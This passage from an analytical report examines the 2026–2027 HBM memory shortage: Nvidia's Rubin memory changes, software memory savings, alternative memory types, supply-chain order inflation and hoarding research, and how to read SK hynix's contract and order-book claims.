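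These reports are compatible if Nvidia wants 8-high stacks for a minority of Rubins. If 30% of Rubins had 192 GB and the rest had 288 GB, the average would be 259 GB. For Rubin Ultra, a forecaster has little basis for a range narrower than 192 to 384 GB.

### Why Rubin's published bandwidth fell

Nvidia's cut to Rubin's memory bandwidth, from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, is ambiguous evidence of scarcity. With eight stacks, the old figure required 10.7 gigabits per second on each connection and the new one requires 9.4, both above the HBM4 standard's maximum of 8. According to TechRadar, Nvidia's target was only 13 TB/s in early 2025 and then rose to 20.5 and 22, so Rubin's memory is still much faster than Nvidia first planned.

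Nvidia may have lowered the speed to get enough memory from its suppliers. According to a SemiAnalysis note cited by TechRadar, SK hynix and Samsung were struggling to reach 22 TB/s. Low yield could also explain the change, if the makers could reach the higher speed but too few stacks passed at it. For example, if 60% of stacks passed at the higher speed and 80% at the lower one, lowering the speed would give a third more usable stacks from the same wafers.

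If Nvidia slowed the memory because of poor signal quality between the stacks and the processor, the change would have nothing to do with memory supply. Hardwareluxx says signal quality is why Nvidia also slowed NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, but neither Hardwareluxx nor Nvidia has explained the change in memory speed. Nvidia's page for the eight-GPU board for a time listed the earlier figure of 22 TB/s per GPU, marked as preliminary.

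Nvidia lists 2 TB of memory for that board. Eight 24 GB stacks of 8-high HBM4 per GPU would give it only about 1.5 TB, so its lower capacity is not a sign that it uses 8-high stacks.

AMD's MI455X reaches 23.3 TB/s with slower connections because it has 12 stacks. With 8-high stacks, it would hold 288 GB and need 96 DRAM dies, the same as a Rubin with 12-high stacks, while keeping its higher bandwidth. It would need four more base dies and a larger package than the Rubin.

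### Shortage or cost

SK hynix treats the move to shorter stacks as a sign that demand far exceeds supply. As 이 reports, the company told investors that customers want more stacks to build more accelerators from a limited amount of memory. It also said that denser HBM4E dies would offset much of the lost capacity. An 8-high HBM4E stack holds only 11% less than a 12-high HBM4 stack, though a denser die may take up more of the wafer. SK hynix has a reason to prefer this reading, because investors worried that shorter stacks would mean lower sales.

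Nvidia may instead be trying to cut costs. At TrendForce's average HBM price for 2027, the memory in a 288 GB Rubin costs about $8,500. At a 10–20% higher price per gigabyte, 192 GB would cost $6,300 to $6,800, saving roughly $1,700 to $2,300. According to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Bernstein expects a much higher HBM4 price of $53 per gigabyte, which would raise the saving to between $3,100 and $4,100.

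These explanations predict different purchases. A company short of memory would buy all it could and spread it over more accelerators, while a company trying to save money would build as many accelerators as planned and buy less memory. Nvidia has not published its HBM orders for 2027, so this test isn't possible yet.

Nvidia's use of another kind of memory also supports the shortage explanation. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia halved the low-power DRAM (LPDDR) supplied with Vera, Rubin's companion processor. Memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of Nvidia's needs, and Nvidia wanted to ship more units. If every unit uses half as much memory, the same allocation is enough for 120% of the original number of units. Nvidia still lists the larger amount as a maximum.

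World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* also reports industry talk that a lack of HBM4 has delayed large-scale Rubin shipments from late 2026 to the first half of 2027. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass higher memory costs on to its customers, which would weaken Nvidia's reason to economise on memory. The customers still have a reason to economise, since TrendForce (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

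Technical problems probably contribute too. TrendForce says makers may not get 12-high HBM4E approved and into volume production in time, and Wang's August report mentions heat and packaging yields. TrendForce also thinks Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections, with selling more GPUs second. That view doesn't fit SK hynix's account very well.

Shortage is probably the main reason for the smaller designs, with cost second. The two are hard to separate because the shortage caused much of the price increase. The redesigns also suggest that Nvidia intends to use the memory, since a company stockpiling HBM would have little reason to change its products, though the finished accelerators could still end up in a warehouse.

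### Software that needs less memory

Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits reduces both the memory the model takes up and the data the chip reads for each token. The table uses the earlier Llama example to show how much of the lost capacity this can recover. Half a byte is 4 bits.

| Rubin's memory | Bytes per weight | Bytes per cached number | Requests held | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
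| 288 GB | 1 | 1 | 144 | 10,700 |
| 192 GB | 1 | 1 | 78 | 8,700 |
| 192 GB | 0.5 | 1 | 105 | 11,700 |
| 192 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 210 | 23,400 |

Four-bit weights alone more than make up for the smaller memory. Also shrinking the key-value cache doubles output again, because at this request length most of the data the chip reads is cache. These figures are upper limits and leave out the work of converting numbers between formats.

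Developers already use much of this saving. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with most of its weights stored in about 4 bits each, so that its 117 billion parameters fit on one 80 GB GPU. At 16 bits they would need 234 GB. Little saving remains for a model already at 4 bits, since going to 2 bits would at best halve its size again and would probably reduce its accuracy. Training benefits less because the optimizer's running averages need more precision.

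A model's design can shrink the cache further. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At one byte per number, that is 35 kilobytes per token, compared with 164 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. This helps most with long documents and long chains of reasoning, and hardly at all with short requests, where the weights take up most of the memory. Developers have to choose the design before training or else retrain the model, so they cannot easily apply it to models already in service.

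Other savings require no change to the model. Recasens and colleagues found that operators of small models can sometimes give up spare memory with little loss of speed. Operators can also move the caches of paused conversations out of HBM. The UDN commentary describes Nvidia's plan to put them in flash memory, and SK hynix told investors that it is expanding its supply of flash drives for this purpose. This works for users who return after a break, but the chip has to copy the cache back into HBM before it can continue the answer.

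### Accelerators with other kinds of memory

SRAM is fast memory built into the processor itself. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for serving models, has about 500 MB of it with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s, according to Hashrate Index. The chip has four times Rubin's memory bandwidth but less than 0.2% of its capacity. Storing Llama 3.1 70B at one byte per weight would take 140 of these chips, and each 8,000-token request would fill nearly three more.

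SRAM-based chips suit customers who will pay for very fast answers. Nvidia sells them in racks that work alongside Rubin, and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. This figure is a projection rather than a measurement, and the combined system still uses HBM. SRAM relieves a memory shortage but takes up space on logic wafers, which are also scarce.

GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, is cheaper than HBM but slower. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX with 128 GB of it, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, and the UDN commentary says the chip is for reading prompts. GDDR can work for this stage, called prefill, because prefill needs little bandwidth. In the earlier example, reading the weights during the 64 milliseconds of arithmetic requires only 1.1 TB/s. Nvidia's current product page lists five kinds of rack for the Rubin platform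 but none for CPX, so it would be unwise to count on large savings from the chip.

LPDDR offers more capacity but even less bandwidth. Hashrate Index lists 1.5 TB of memory and 1.2 TB/s for the Vera processor. At that speed, reading Llama's weights once takes 58 milliseconds, so a single user would get at most 17 tokens per second. That bandwidth is acceptable for overnight jobs or for storing paused conversations. TrendForce reports that other chip designers are also considering LPDDR, but LPDDR is scarce too. If it needs about as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, replacing a gigabyte of HBM with LPDDR frees roughly two thirds of the DRAM wafer area, and the LPDDR uses the rest.

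High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory much as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson propose it to get about ten times HBM's capacity with similar bandwidth. Flash takes longer to begin each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold weights or a fixed library of documents, but not a cache that grows with every token. It would also be a poor choice for training, which rewrites the weights at every step. Sandisk, which is developing the technology, said in 2025 that it planned its first samples for the second half of 2026. Even on that schedule, the effect on HBM demand in 2027 would be small.

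### Whether savings reduce total demand

In the earlier example of a shortage, makers could supply 100 units of HBM and buyers could use 130. If software cut the memory needed for each piece of work by 23%, all the work would fit into 100 units and the shortage would end. This assumes that people do not use AI more when it becomes cheaper.

If a new method halves the memory needed per token, total memory demand rises only if usage more than doubles. How strongly usage must respond to price for that to happen depends on how far the price falls. If the price of a token also halves, usage has to rise by a little over 1% for each 1% fall in price. If other costs limit the price drop to 30%, usage has to rise by nearly 2% for each 1% fall.

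Memory demand has kept growing despite the savings. IT Home's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), citing TrendForce, reports that larger models, longer contexts and growing caches are raising demand for server DRAM and flash drives. Nvidia, which has an interest in high estimates, says that AI agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional applications. Neither source shows how much of the growth comes from lower prices rather than from better models, which would have attracted more use anyway.

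In 2027, makers will probably sell all the HBM they can produce even if software improves quickly, and the memory savings will let operators do more work with each gigabyte. Savings are more likely to leave HBM unsold in 2029 or 2030, if the new factories open on schedule and usage grows more slowly than efficiency.

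## Understanding why scarcity inflates orders

When orders exceed supply, one common method of allocation is to fill the same fraction of every order. This gives more to buyers who order more, whether or not they need it.

Suppose supply is 100 units, split in proportion to orders, and two buyers need 70 each. If both order 70, each gets 50. If Buyer A orders 140 and Buyer B still orders 70, A gets about 67 and B gets about 33.

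| | B orders 70 | B orders 140 |
|---|---|---|
| A orders 70 | A 50, B 50 | A 33, B 67 |
| A orders 140 | A 67, B 33 | A 50, B 50 |

A does better by ordering 140 whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both order 140, each gets 50, the same as if they had ordered only what they needed. But the supplier now sees orders for 280 when the two buyers need only 140 between them.

Total orders can keep rising past 140. To get its full 70 units while B orders 70, A has to order 163. B then has to order 381 to get 70, and A has to order 889 in response. No pair of orders satisfies both, because they can't both receive 70 units out of 100.

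### How far buyers exaggerate

Over-ordering is risky if the supplier might deliver everything. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) modeled this risk in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Several identical buyers place orders before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. Each buyer loses money on every unit it lacks and on every unit left over. If output falls short, the supplier divides it in proportion to orders. Lee and colleagues proved that buyers then order more than they would if supply were unlimited, even though they all calculate their costs correctly.

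A simplified version shows what determines the size of the exaggeration. Take the two buyers above, and suppose that supply is equally likely to be 100 units or enough to fill every order. Buyers have to accept what arrives. If both order the same amount *z*, one more unit on a buyer's order brings it 25 ÷ *z* more units when supply is scarce, and one useless unit when supply is plentiful. These effects balance when

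order = 25 × cost of a missing unit ÷ cost of a surplus unit

If the result is below 70, buyers simply order the 70 they need.

| Missing unit costs, compared with a surplus unit | Each buyer orders | Supplier sees | Real need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 times as much | 125 | 250 | 140 |
| 10 times as much | 250 | 500 | 140 |

If buyers can cancel for free, ordering more than they need costs them nothing, so their orders have no upper limit. A non-refundable deposit discourages over-ordering because buyers lose money on every unit they cancel.

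Once buyers exaggerate, the formula no longer depends on how much they need. Two buyers who needed 60 units each would also order 125 or 250. This is an extreme case, but it helps explain why Lee and colleagues conclude that orders placed under rationing have "little or even negative" value as information. Their companion article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), describes how Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular printer and could not tell real orders from phantom ones until it lifted the limits and many resellers cancelled.

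### The bullwhip effect

Shortage gaming is one of four causes that Lee and colleagues give for the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, and to vary more at each step away from the final customer. The others are ordering in large batches, stocking up when prices are low, and forecasting. Forecasting contributes because a buyer whose sales jump expects sales to stay high, so it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra to prepare for the higher sales.

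Their equations show that forecasting alone can make orders fluctuate more than sales. Suppose half of any surprise in one period's demand carries over into the next. With immediate delivery, the variance of orders (a standard measure of how much they fluctuate) is 1.75 times that of sales. With a four-period delay, it is 2.9 times, because the buyer has to forecast further ahead. Memory takes months to make and package, so orders for it would swing more than accelerator sales even if no buyer expected rationing.

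When buyers expect rationing, rising forecasts and padded orders reinforce each other. A company that sees its sales jump raises its forecast, guesses that its rivals are doing the same, and orders extra to protect its share of supply. In a slump it stops ordering the extra, so its orders fall further than demand.

Lee and colleagues also note that an imaginary shortage can set off the same behaviour, and they recommend that suppliers share accurate information about production. But memory makers' public statements that they are sold out for years, even if true, may encourage customers to ask for more, and the larger requests then look like further evidence of a shortage.

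### Other ways to divide scarce supply

Buyers gain from exaggerating their orders only under some allocation rules. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) compares three such rules. Proportional allocation is the rule used above, and linear allocation takes the same number of units off every order. Cachon and Lariviere found that under either of these two rules there may be no stable set of orders, and a buyer can then justify an order of any size above its need.

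Uniform allocation offers every buyer an equal share, and whatever small buyers leave goes to the larger ones. With 100 units and two buyers who need 30 and 90, the first gets 30 and the second gets 70. Ordering 200 would not get the second buyer any more, so buyers order what they need.

However, Cachon and Lariviere show in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) that no allocation rule can both make buyers order truthfully and maximise their combined profits. A uniform rule, for instance, can't give more to a buyer who would make better use of it. They also found that a supplier may build more capacity when buyers can gain by exaggerating their orders than when they order truthfully, yet its capacity will still look far too small next to the exaggerated orders. A maker with orders for twice its supply may therefore have built a sensible amount of capacity.

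Suppliers can also allocate by past purchases, as General Motors did with its dealers. This removes the reward for placing a large order during a shortage, but it encourages buyers to purchase more beforehand. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, found that buyers increase their sales when demand is low to earn a larger allocation later.

Another remedy limits how much buyers can change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and is then bound by it. A first forecast of 100 units can become a final order of anything from about 60 to 150. Such a contract discourages a buyer from asking for three times its need, but the buyer can still exaggerate by 40% and later cut the order back to what it needs.

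None of the three HBM makers publishes its allocation rule. They negotiate with a handful of customers whose products they know well, so they probably don't cut every order by the same percentage. The proportional example is therefore more useful for showing that buyers have an incentive to inflate orders than for estimating how strong that incentive is.

### Duplicate orders and mistaken investment

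A buyer can also place its full order with two suppliers and cancel one order when the other arrives. After the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of stock in 2001, *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) examined how such orders affect a manufacturer that doesn't recognise them.

Their manufacturer sells through two distributors. Customers arrive at random, and some of those who find both distributors out of stock order from both. They cancel the second order when the first arrives, and cancel everything if they run out of patience. The manufacturer counts each order as a separate customer, so its estimate is too high:

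estimated demand = true demand × (1 + share of customers who duplicate × share of time both are out of stock)

Suppose true demand is 100 a week, and half of customers place duplicate orders when both distributors are out of stock, which happens 40% of the time. The manufacturer then estimates demand at 120. With two distributors, the estimate can be at most twice the true demand. The manufacturer also mistakes cancelled duplicates for lost sales and concludes that customers are less patient than they are, which gives it another reason to expand.

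A manufacturer that doesn't know its customers are placing duplicate orders can at first build too little capacity. Those customers take whichever unit comes first, so when capacity is scarce, adding more saves more sales than the manufacturer expects. But in every numerical experiment in which the manufacturer kept updating its estimates and adjusting its capacity, it ended up with too much. In one example the excess was 20%, according to MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. Plambeck told the publication that the model was "not very realistic" and was meant to teach a lesson. She also said that Intel and other chip companies considered their bookings data irrelevant because they could not separate duplicates from real demand. Suppliers that already discount their order books for this reason will be harder to mislead.

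Armony and Plambeck propose matching orders from the same customer and counting each pair once. The manufacturer in their model can do this because both distributors buy from it. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are competitors and can't see each other's order books. Sharing that information would also be legally dangerous, since the three already face a lawsuit alleging that they coordinated their shift to HBM, as Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* reports. If an HBM buyer places its full order with all three, its demand could therefore appear three times as large as it is.

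### Hoarding when there is no reason to

All of this research assumes that buyers gain by over-ordering. Sterman and Dogan tested what happens when buyers gain nothing by it, in *"I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here"* (2015). They used data from the Beer Game, a simulation in which four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each player orders from the next one up the chain and pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders.

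The researchers removed every sensible reason to hoard. Customers bought exactly four cases a week throughout, and all the players knew it. Prices never changed, and the factory had no capacity limit. Each supplier had a single customer, so nobody competed for supply. The best strategy was to order four cases every week, yet 22% of participants placed orders of more than 100 cases in a week, over 25 times customer demand.

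*When Less Leads to More*, an earlier analysis by Dogan and Sterman, covers 240 players who each played for 48 weeks under these conditions. Only nine ordered four cases every week, and the largest weekly order was 40,000. Most players gave little weight to beer they had already ordered, with the median at about a sixth of the correct weight, so they kept reordering beer that had not yet arrived.

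Some players also seem to have fallen into a loop. They ordered slightly too much, their supplier ran out, and deliveries slowed, so they ordered further ahead, which made the next delay longer. Adding this loop to the standard model raised the average share of variation it explained from 24% to 56% for the 11 retailers, wholesalers and distributors whose behaviour it had explained worst. This group is small and was chosen because the first model had failed, but Sterman and Dogan later also estimated that hoarding was strongest among the players with the largest orders.

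The 22% is not a reliable estimate for companies that buy HBM, because they have forecasting staff, contracts and a lot of money at stake. However, experienced managers also produce wild swings in the game, according to Sterman (2020) in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*. Data from real shops suggest a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examines 3,251 products in a chain of 73 stores over 1,370 days, and finds that stores rushed to build private stocks when they expected a shortage. These runs increased measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19%.

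The right remedy for hoarding depends on why buyers hoard. Sterman (2015) argues in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that purchase limits should work if buyers are hoarding out of calculation, but could make things worse if they are hoarding out of fear, because a limit seems to confirm the shortage.

### Why a larger reserve can be sensible

Companies keep a safety stock because demand varies and replacements take time to arrive. The model that Lee and colleagues use for forecasting gives a simple formula when one week's demand says nothing about the next:

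safety stock = *K* × σ × √lead time

σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand, a measure of how far demand typically differs from its average. The lead time is in weeks and includes the interval between orders. *K* depends on how costly it is to run out, and a *K* of 1.65 covers demand 95% of the time.

Suppose an accelerator designer uses 1,000 HBM stacks a week on average, with a standard deviation of 200. If the lead time rises from 4 to 16 weeks, the sensible reserve doubles:

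| Lead time | Safety stock | On order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 660 stacks | 4,000 | 4,660 |
| 16 weeks | 1,320 stacks | 16,000 | 17,320 |

The reserve grows only with the square root of the lead time because high and low weeks partly cancel out. The amount on order grows in direct proportion to the lead time, since the designer has to order 16 weeks' worth of stacks before the first one arrives. The designer's open orders quadruple, although it uses no more memory than before. If it spreads the extra orders over a year, its weekly orders rise from 1,000 to about 1,240 and then fall back. A supplier could easily mistake this for a surge in demand followed by a slump.

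The formula assumes that the lead time is fixed. If it varies with a standard deviation of two weeks, the usual extension of the formula raises the reserve for a 16-week lead time from 1,320 stacks to about 3,550. Covering demand 99% of the time instead of 95% would add another 41%. Deliveries could well be late for a product that needs customer approval, so a reserve of several weeks' demand would not be good evidence of hoarding.

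The formula assumes the supplier can deliver the extra stacks, but in a shortage they come out of other buyers' supply. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) found in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* that Beer Game players who started with extra stock placed steadier orders, because they had a buffer against their partners' mistakes. A reserve is therefore much more useful if it is built before a shortage than during one.

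### Five kinds of excess order

Orders can exceed current use for several reasons, and each leaves different evidence.

| Kind of order | What the buyer does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | Orders the same units from several suppliers and keeps the first to arrive | Cancellations at one supplier soon after deliveries from another |
| Inflated order | Asks one supplier for more than it needs, expecting a cut | Smaller or postponed orders once the supplier offers the full amount |
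| Safety stock | Takes delivery and keeps a reserve | Inventory that grows relative to use, then levels off |
| Early reservation | Claims output now for a later need | Distant delivery dates, with little change in current stock |
| Buying to deny rivals supply | Takes units that it can't use profitably | Large idle stock or unused contracts, with no effort to resell |

Duplicate and inflated orders are almost invisible while the shortage lasts, because the cancellations that would expose them come later.

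Britain's electricity grid shows how early reservations add up. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion article by a finance company's technology chief, reports that applications for connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres. Developers apply early, and for more than they need, because they could lose their place by waiting. The regulator has proposed commitment fees to identify the serious projects. A place in that queue has been cheap compared with an HBM contract, so memory orders are probably less inflated than grid applications.

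Denying supply to rivals is the hardest motive to prove, because a large stock could equally be a cautious reserve, and only internal documents are likely to show which it is. It is also an odd reason to stockpile HBM, since a designer can keep the memory from rivals just as well, and earn money, by building it into accelerators and selling them. Leaving HBM idle for this purpose would make sense only if the designer lacked the logic dies or packaging to use it.

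### HBM and DDR5 as things to hoard

HBM is a poor product to stockpile. It has few buyers, and four US designers took almost all of it in late 2025. A maker needs a customer's approval before its stacks can go into a particular accelerator, and a new generation can make old stock useless for new designs. A designer can't put leftover HBM3E into a Rubin, which uses HBM4, because HBM4 has more data connections. To use up the HBM3E, it would have to keep building older accelerators or sell to one of the few other companies that still do.

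DDR5 follows a common standard and fits servers and PCs from many manufacturers, so a company with too much can use it later or sell it through a broker. Holding it during a shortage may even be profitable if the company sells before prices fall. Hindustan Times reports that the prices of some memory chips rose tenfold in a year.

The earlier formula shows how much this matters. At TrendForce's 2027 price, the HBM in a Rubin costs about $8,500. Suppose a designer loses $25,000 of profit on each accelerator for which it can't get HBM, and that each buyer needs 70 units, as in the two-buyer example.

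| Value that surplus memory keeps | Cost of a surplus unit | Each buyer orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8,500 | 74 |
| Half | $4,250 | 147 |
| 90% | $850 | 735 |

Buyers hardly exaggerate their orders if leftover memory is worthless, but they order ten times what they need if they can resell it at close to full price. The $25,000 profit is only an assumption, and a higher profit would justify more exaggeration for HBM too. Running out of memory is expensive because memory is a minor part of the value of a finished accelerator. This encourages buyers to over-order, while the high cost of storage discourages it.

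HBM has few buyers, so suppliers can check orders more easily. A supplier can compare a chip designer's order with the designer's accelerator plans and the memory in each chip, and can ask whether the designer has enough packaging. But with so few buyers, the remaining errors don't average out. If a customer with half the market overestimates its needs by 20%, total orders are 10% too high, and a single revision by that customer removes all of the excess.

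Companies stockpile HBM when they expect to lose access to it. Chinese customers' purchases from Samsung just before US export controls took effect are the clearest case. Buyers without such a deadline are more likely to reserve future output than to stockpile, because stacks bought today start becoming outdated immediately. A contract for 2028 output can avoid this problem if it lets the buyer take whichever generation is current by then.

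### The buying scramble of late 2026

The most vivid reports of panic buying concern ordinary memory. Hindustan Times describes companies that set up procurement "war rooms", where staff work six days a week phoning brokers and searching for spare stock. Purism, a small American computer maker, checks eBay daily and buys lots of as few as five or 12 units. Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of flash drives, borrowed money to buy chips as soon as they appeared. One car-electronics company paid 40 times its budgeted price for a component.

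Some of these buyers face a genuine shortage. The computer maker Framework had to reduce the memory in machines that customers had already ordered, after its suppliers withdrew from their agreements. Apacer takes whatever chips become available, which looks more like precautionary buying, although the company may use them quickly. The reports don't include the companies' stock levels, so they can't show how much of the buying is for reserves.

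Demand looks larger than it is when buyers send the same request to many brokers, and some companies contact hundreds. If a company that needs 500 modules asks 200 brokers for the full amount, the brokers receive enquiries for 100,000 modules in total. They may raise their prices in response, and higher prices prompt more buyers to start looking. One buyer in the report took five days to approve a payment, found that the price had risen by 50%, and gave up on the purchase. That buyer probably went back to the other brokers with the same request.

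None of this is direct evidence about HBM. Companies can't buy an HBM stack on eBay and put it in a laptop, and accelerator designers buy HBM directly from the makers. Tom's Hardware describes a similar split among buyers of ordinary memory, with large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft using long-term agreements and small ones depending on brokers. Its article retells the Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried, so the two articles count as one source.

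The scramble is indirectly connected to HBM, which takes up wafers that could have made ordinary DRAM, and it shows that this hurts other buyers. Hindustan Times also reports that some large AI companies station employees next to Samsung's factories to check on deliveries every day. This suggests they want the memory soon, but the report doesn't identify the kind of memory, and a company building a reserve would also want its deliveries on time.

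### Duplication one level up

HBM makers may receive duplicate demand even if every accelerator designer orders only the memory it needs to fill its customers' orders. Suppose a cloud company plans a data centre for 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which need 28.8 million gigabytes of HBM. It fears that Nvidia will deliver late, so it also orders AMD accelerators for the same work and intends to keep whichever arrive first. About 67,000 of AMD's MI455X, with 432 gigabytes each, need the same amount of HBM. Nvidia and AMD each reserve memory for their order, so the HBM makers receive requests for 57.6 million gigabytes, twice what the data centre will use.

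Matching customer names would not reveal this, because the memory makers' customers are two different companies. The same thing can happen another level up if an AI developer asks several cloud companies to quote for the same computing capacity and each orders accelerators in anticipation.

Practical obstacles limit such duplication. Accelerators from different designers need different software, and often different racks and cooling, so a cloud company can't switch freely between them. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, and may want these as well as Nvidia's. A company with enough customers and electricity may use both orders, in which case the second was not a duplicate. The best way to check is to compare the orders with the electricity available, since a site with power for 100,000 Rubins can't also run another 67,000 large accelerators.

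Small exaggerations at successive levels also multiply. If cloud companies order 20% more accelerators than they need, and chip designers order 20% more memory than those accelerators require, memory makers receive orders for 144 units when only 100 are needed. If each level adds 41%, orders reach about twice the need. SK hynix's statement that requests exceed twice its supply could then be accurate even if it had enough supply for everyone and no single company had doubled its order.

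## Reading contracts, purchase commitments and prices

Suppliers count many things as demand, from a casual enquiry to a factory that a customer has helped pay for. One way to rank them is by how much the buyer would lose by backing out.

| Reservation | What the buyer loses by backing out |
|---|---|
| Request | Nothing |
| Forecast | Some credibility with the supplier |
| Cancellable order | A fee, or nothing |
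| Agreement with a deposit | The deposit |
| Take-or-pay contract | The full price, minus what the memory fetches on resale |
| Money spent on a supplier's plant | Everything spent so far |

A take-or-pay contract makes the buyer pay for an agreed volume even if it doesn't take delivery. Micron has introduced such contracts, according to Vellante (2026) in *Micron's memory boom*. A buyer can also fund a supplier's capacity. For example, Nvidia is investing $1.1 billion to reserve capacity at KYEC, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

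Money spent on a plant is the best evidence of what a buyer expected when it paid, but it has less influence on the buyer later, because the money is gone whether or not the buyer places orders. A deposit that the supplier credits against deliveries, by contrast, gives the buyer a reason to keep buying until the credit runs out.

Even a firm contract doesn't prove that the buyer will use the memory. The earlier example of over-ordering assumed that the HBM for one Rubin costs $8,500 and that a designer loses $25,000 of profit on each accelerator it can't build. Reserving memory for one more accelerator is then worthwhile if

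chance of needing it × $25,000 > chance of not needing it × cost of backing out

| Terms | Cost of backing out | Worth reserving if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $0 | 0% |
| 20% deposit | $1,700 | 6% |
| 30% deposit | $2,550 | 9% |
| Take-or-pay, memory resells at half price | $4,250 | 15% |
| Take-or-pay, no resale value | $8,500 | 25% |

A designer could therefore sensibly sign a take-or-pay contract for memory that it will probably never use. This result depends on the assumed profit, and at $10,000 per accelerator the last threshold rises to 46%. Deposits get rid of frivolous requests but are much less effective at deterring a rich buyer that wants insurance.

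### Which terms to look for

Memory makers like to publish the number of customers who have signed, the length of the agreements and the share of capacity they cover. The terms that would show how firm an agreement is usually stay secret:

- the minimum volume in each year, and whether the buyer can postpone it
- the lowest price the buyer must pay if the market falls
- whether the supplier keeps the deposit after a cancellation
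- whether the buyer can switch between HBM and ordinary DRAM, or to a newer generation
- whether the buyer can resell what it doesn't need

The minimum price and the deposit together determine when a buyer would save money by breaking the contract. If the minimum is $3.00 per gigabit and the buyer has paid a 20% deposit, or $0.60, the buyer saves money by giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere once the same memory sells there for less than $2.40. TrendForce's average HBM price for 2026 was $1.67, so a return to that price would make the contract worth breaking. Lawsuits and the fear of losing a supplier would hold some buyers back, though buyers did break memory contracts in past downturns.

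### SK hynix's claims

On its October earnings call, SK hynix described its order book in three ways, each based on a different kind of reservation.

| Claim | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term agreements cover over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Signed agreements | How much of the volume is HBM |
| DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029 | Signed agreements and volumes under discussion | How much of 2029 customers have signed for |
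| Requests exceed twice supply | Requests | Which period they cover, and how many are duplicates |

The signed agreements are the most solid part of the evidence. SK hynix has them with 14 major customers, usually for five years, at prices that follow the market within an agreed range. It had 10 such customers a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). 董 reports that the agreements also include deposits and other safeguards to ensure that purchase plans become orders, but the company did not say how large the deposits are.

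The company gave the share as a percentage of its total production capacity, which includes a lot of ordinary memory. Cloud companies are among the 14 customers and buy large amounts of server DRAM, so the share of HBM under contract could be well above or below half. The position for 2027 is clearer because SK hynix has settled that year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers.

The claim about 2029 is much weaker. SK hynix plans to keep long-term agreements at about the same share of capacity in later years, so nearly half of the "sold out" volume may never come under one, even if every negotiation goes well. Suppose 55 of every 100 units are under contract and 45 are under discussion. If talks over 15 of those 45 fail, SK hynix has to find other buyers for them, which would be easy in a shortage but hard in a glut. The claim therefore depends on the shortage lasting and is poor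 evidence that it will.

SK hynix told investors that the volumes under discussion come from customers' actual purchasing plans. It also said it checks customers' finances and whether their other suppliers are ready before it invests. These checks should identify a start-up that can't pay, but are less likely to reveal that a wealthy customer is also negotiating with Samsung for the same memory. Korea JoongAng Daily cites local reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have approached both companies for long-term supplies of server memory, in some cases until 2035.

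The claim that requests are more than twice supply came in an answer about customers who want shorter HBM stacks, according to 권 and 박. The company compared the requests with what it can supply today, so the gap is smaller than it sounds if some of them are for later delivery. For example, requests for 200 units are twice a supply of 100, but if they are for next year and HBM supply grows by 50% by then, they exceed it by only a third.

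Nvidia's figures allow a rough check. Its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that in August customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue in the next fiscal year, while supply allowed growth of about 70%. The forecasts were therefore about 18% above what Nvidia could deliver (2.0 ÷ 1.7). If Nvidia takes half of SK hynix's HBM and asks for 18% more than it gets, the other customers would have to ask for 2.8 times what they get to bring total requests to twice supply.

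The requests to SK hynix seem likely to include a good deal of order inflation or to cover more than one year, though Google, Amazon and AMD may really be that short of memory. The check isn't conclusive, because Nvidia may also ask for more memory than its customers' forecasts require. When an analyst asked how fast Nvidia would grow without supply limits, Jensen Huang said only that the number would be a lot higher.

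SK hynix was also trying to persuade investors. On the same call, it presented a plan to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders and said its shares were undervalued.

### Micron and Samsung

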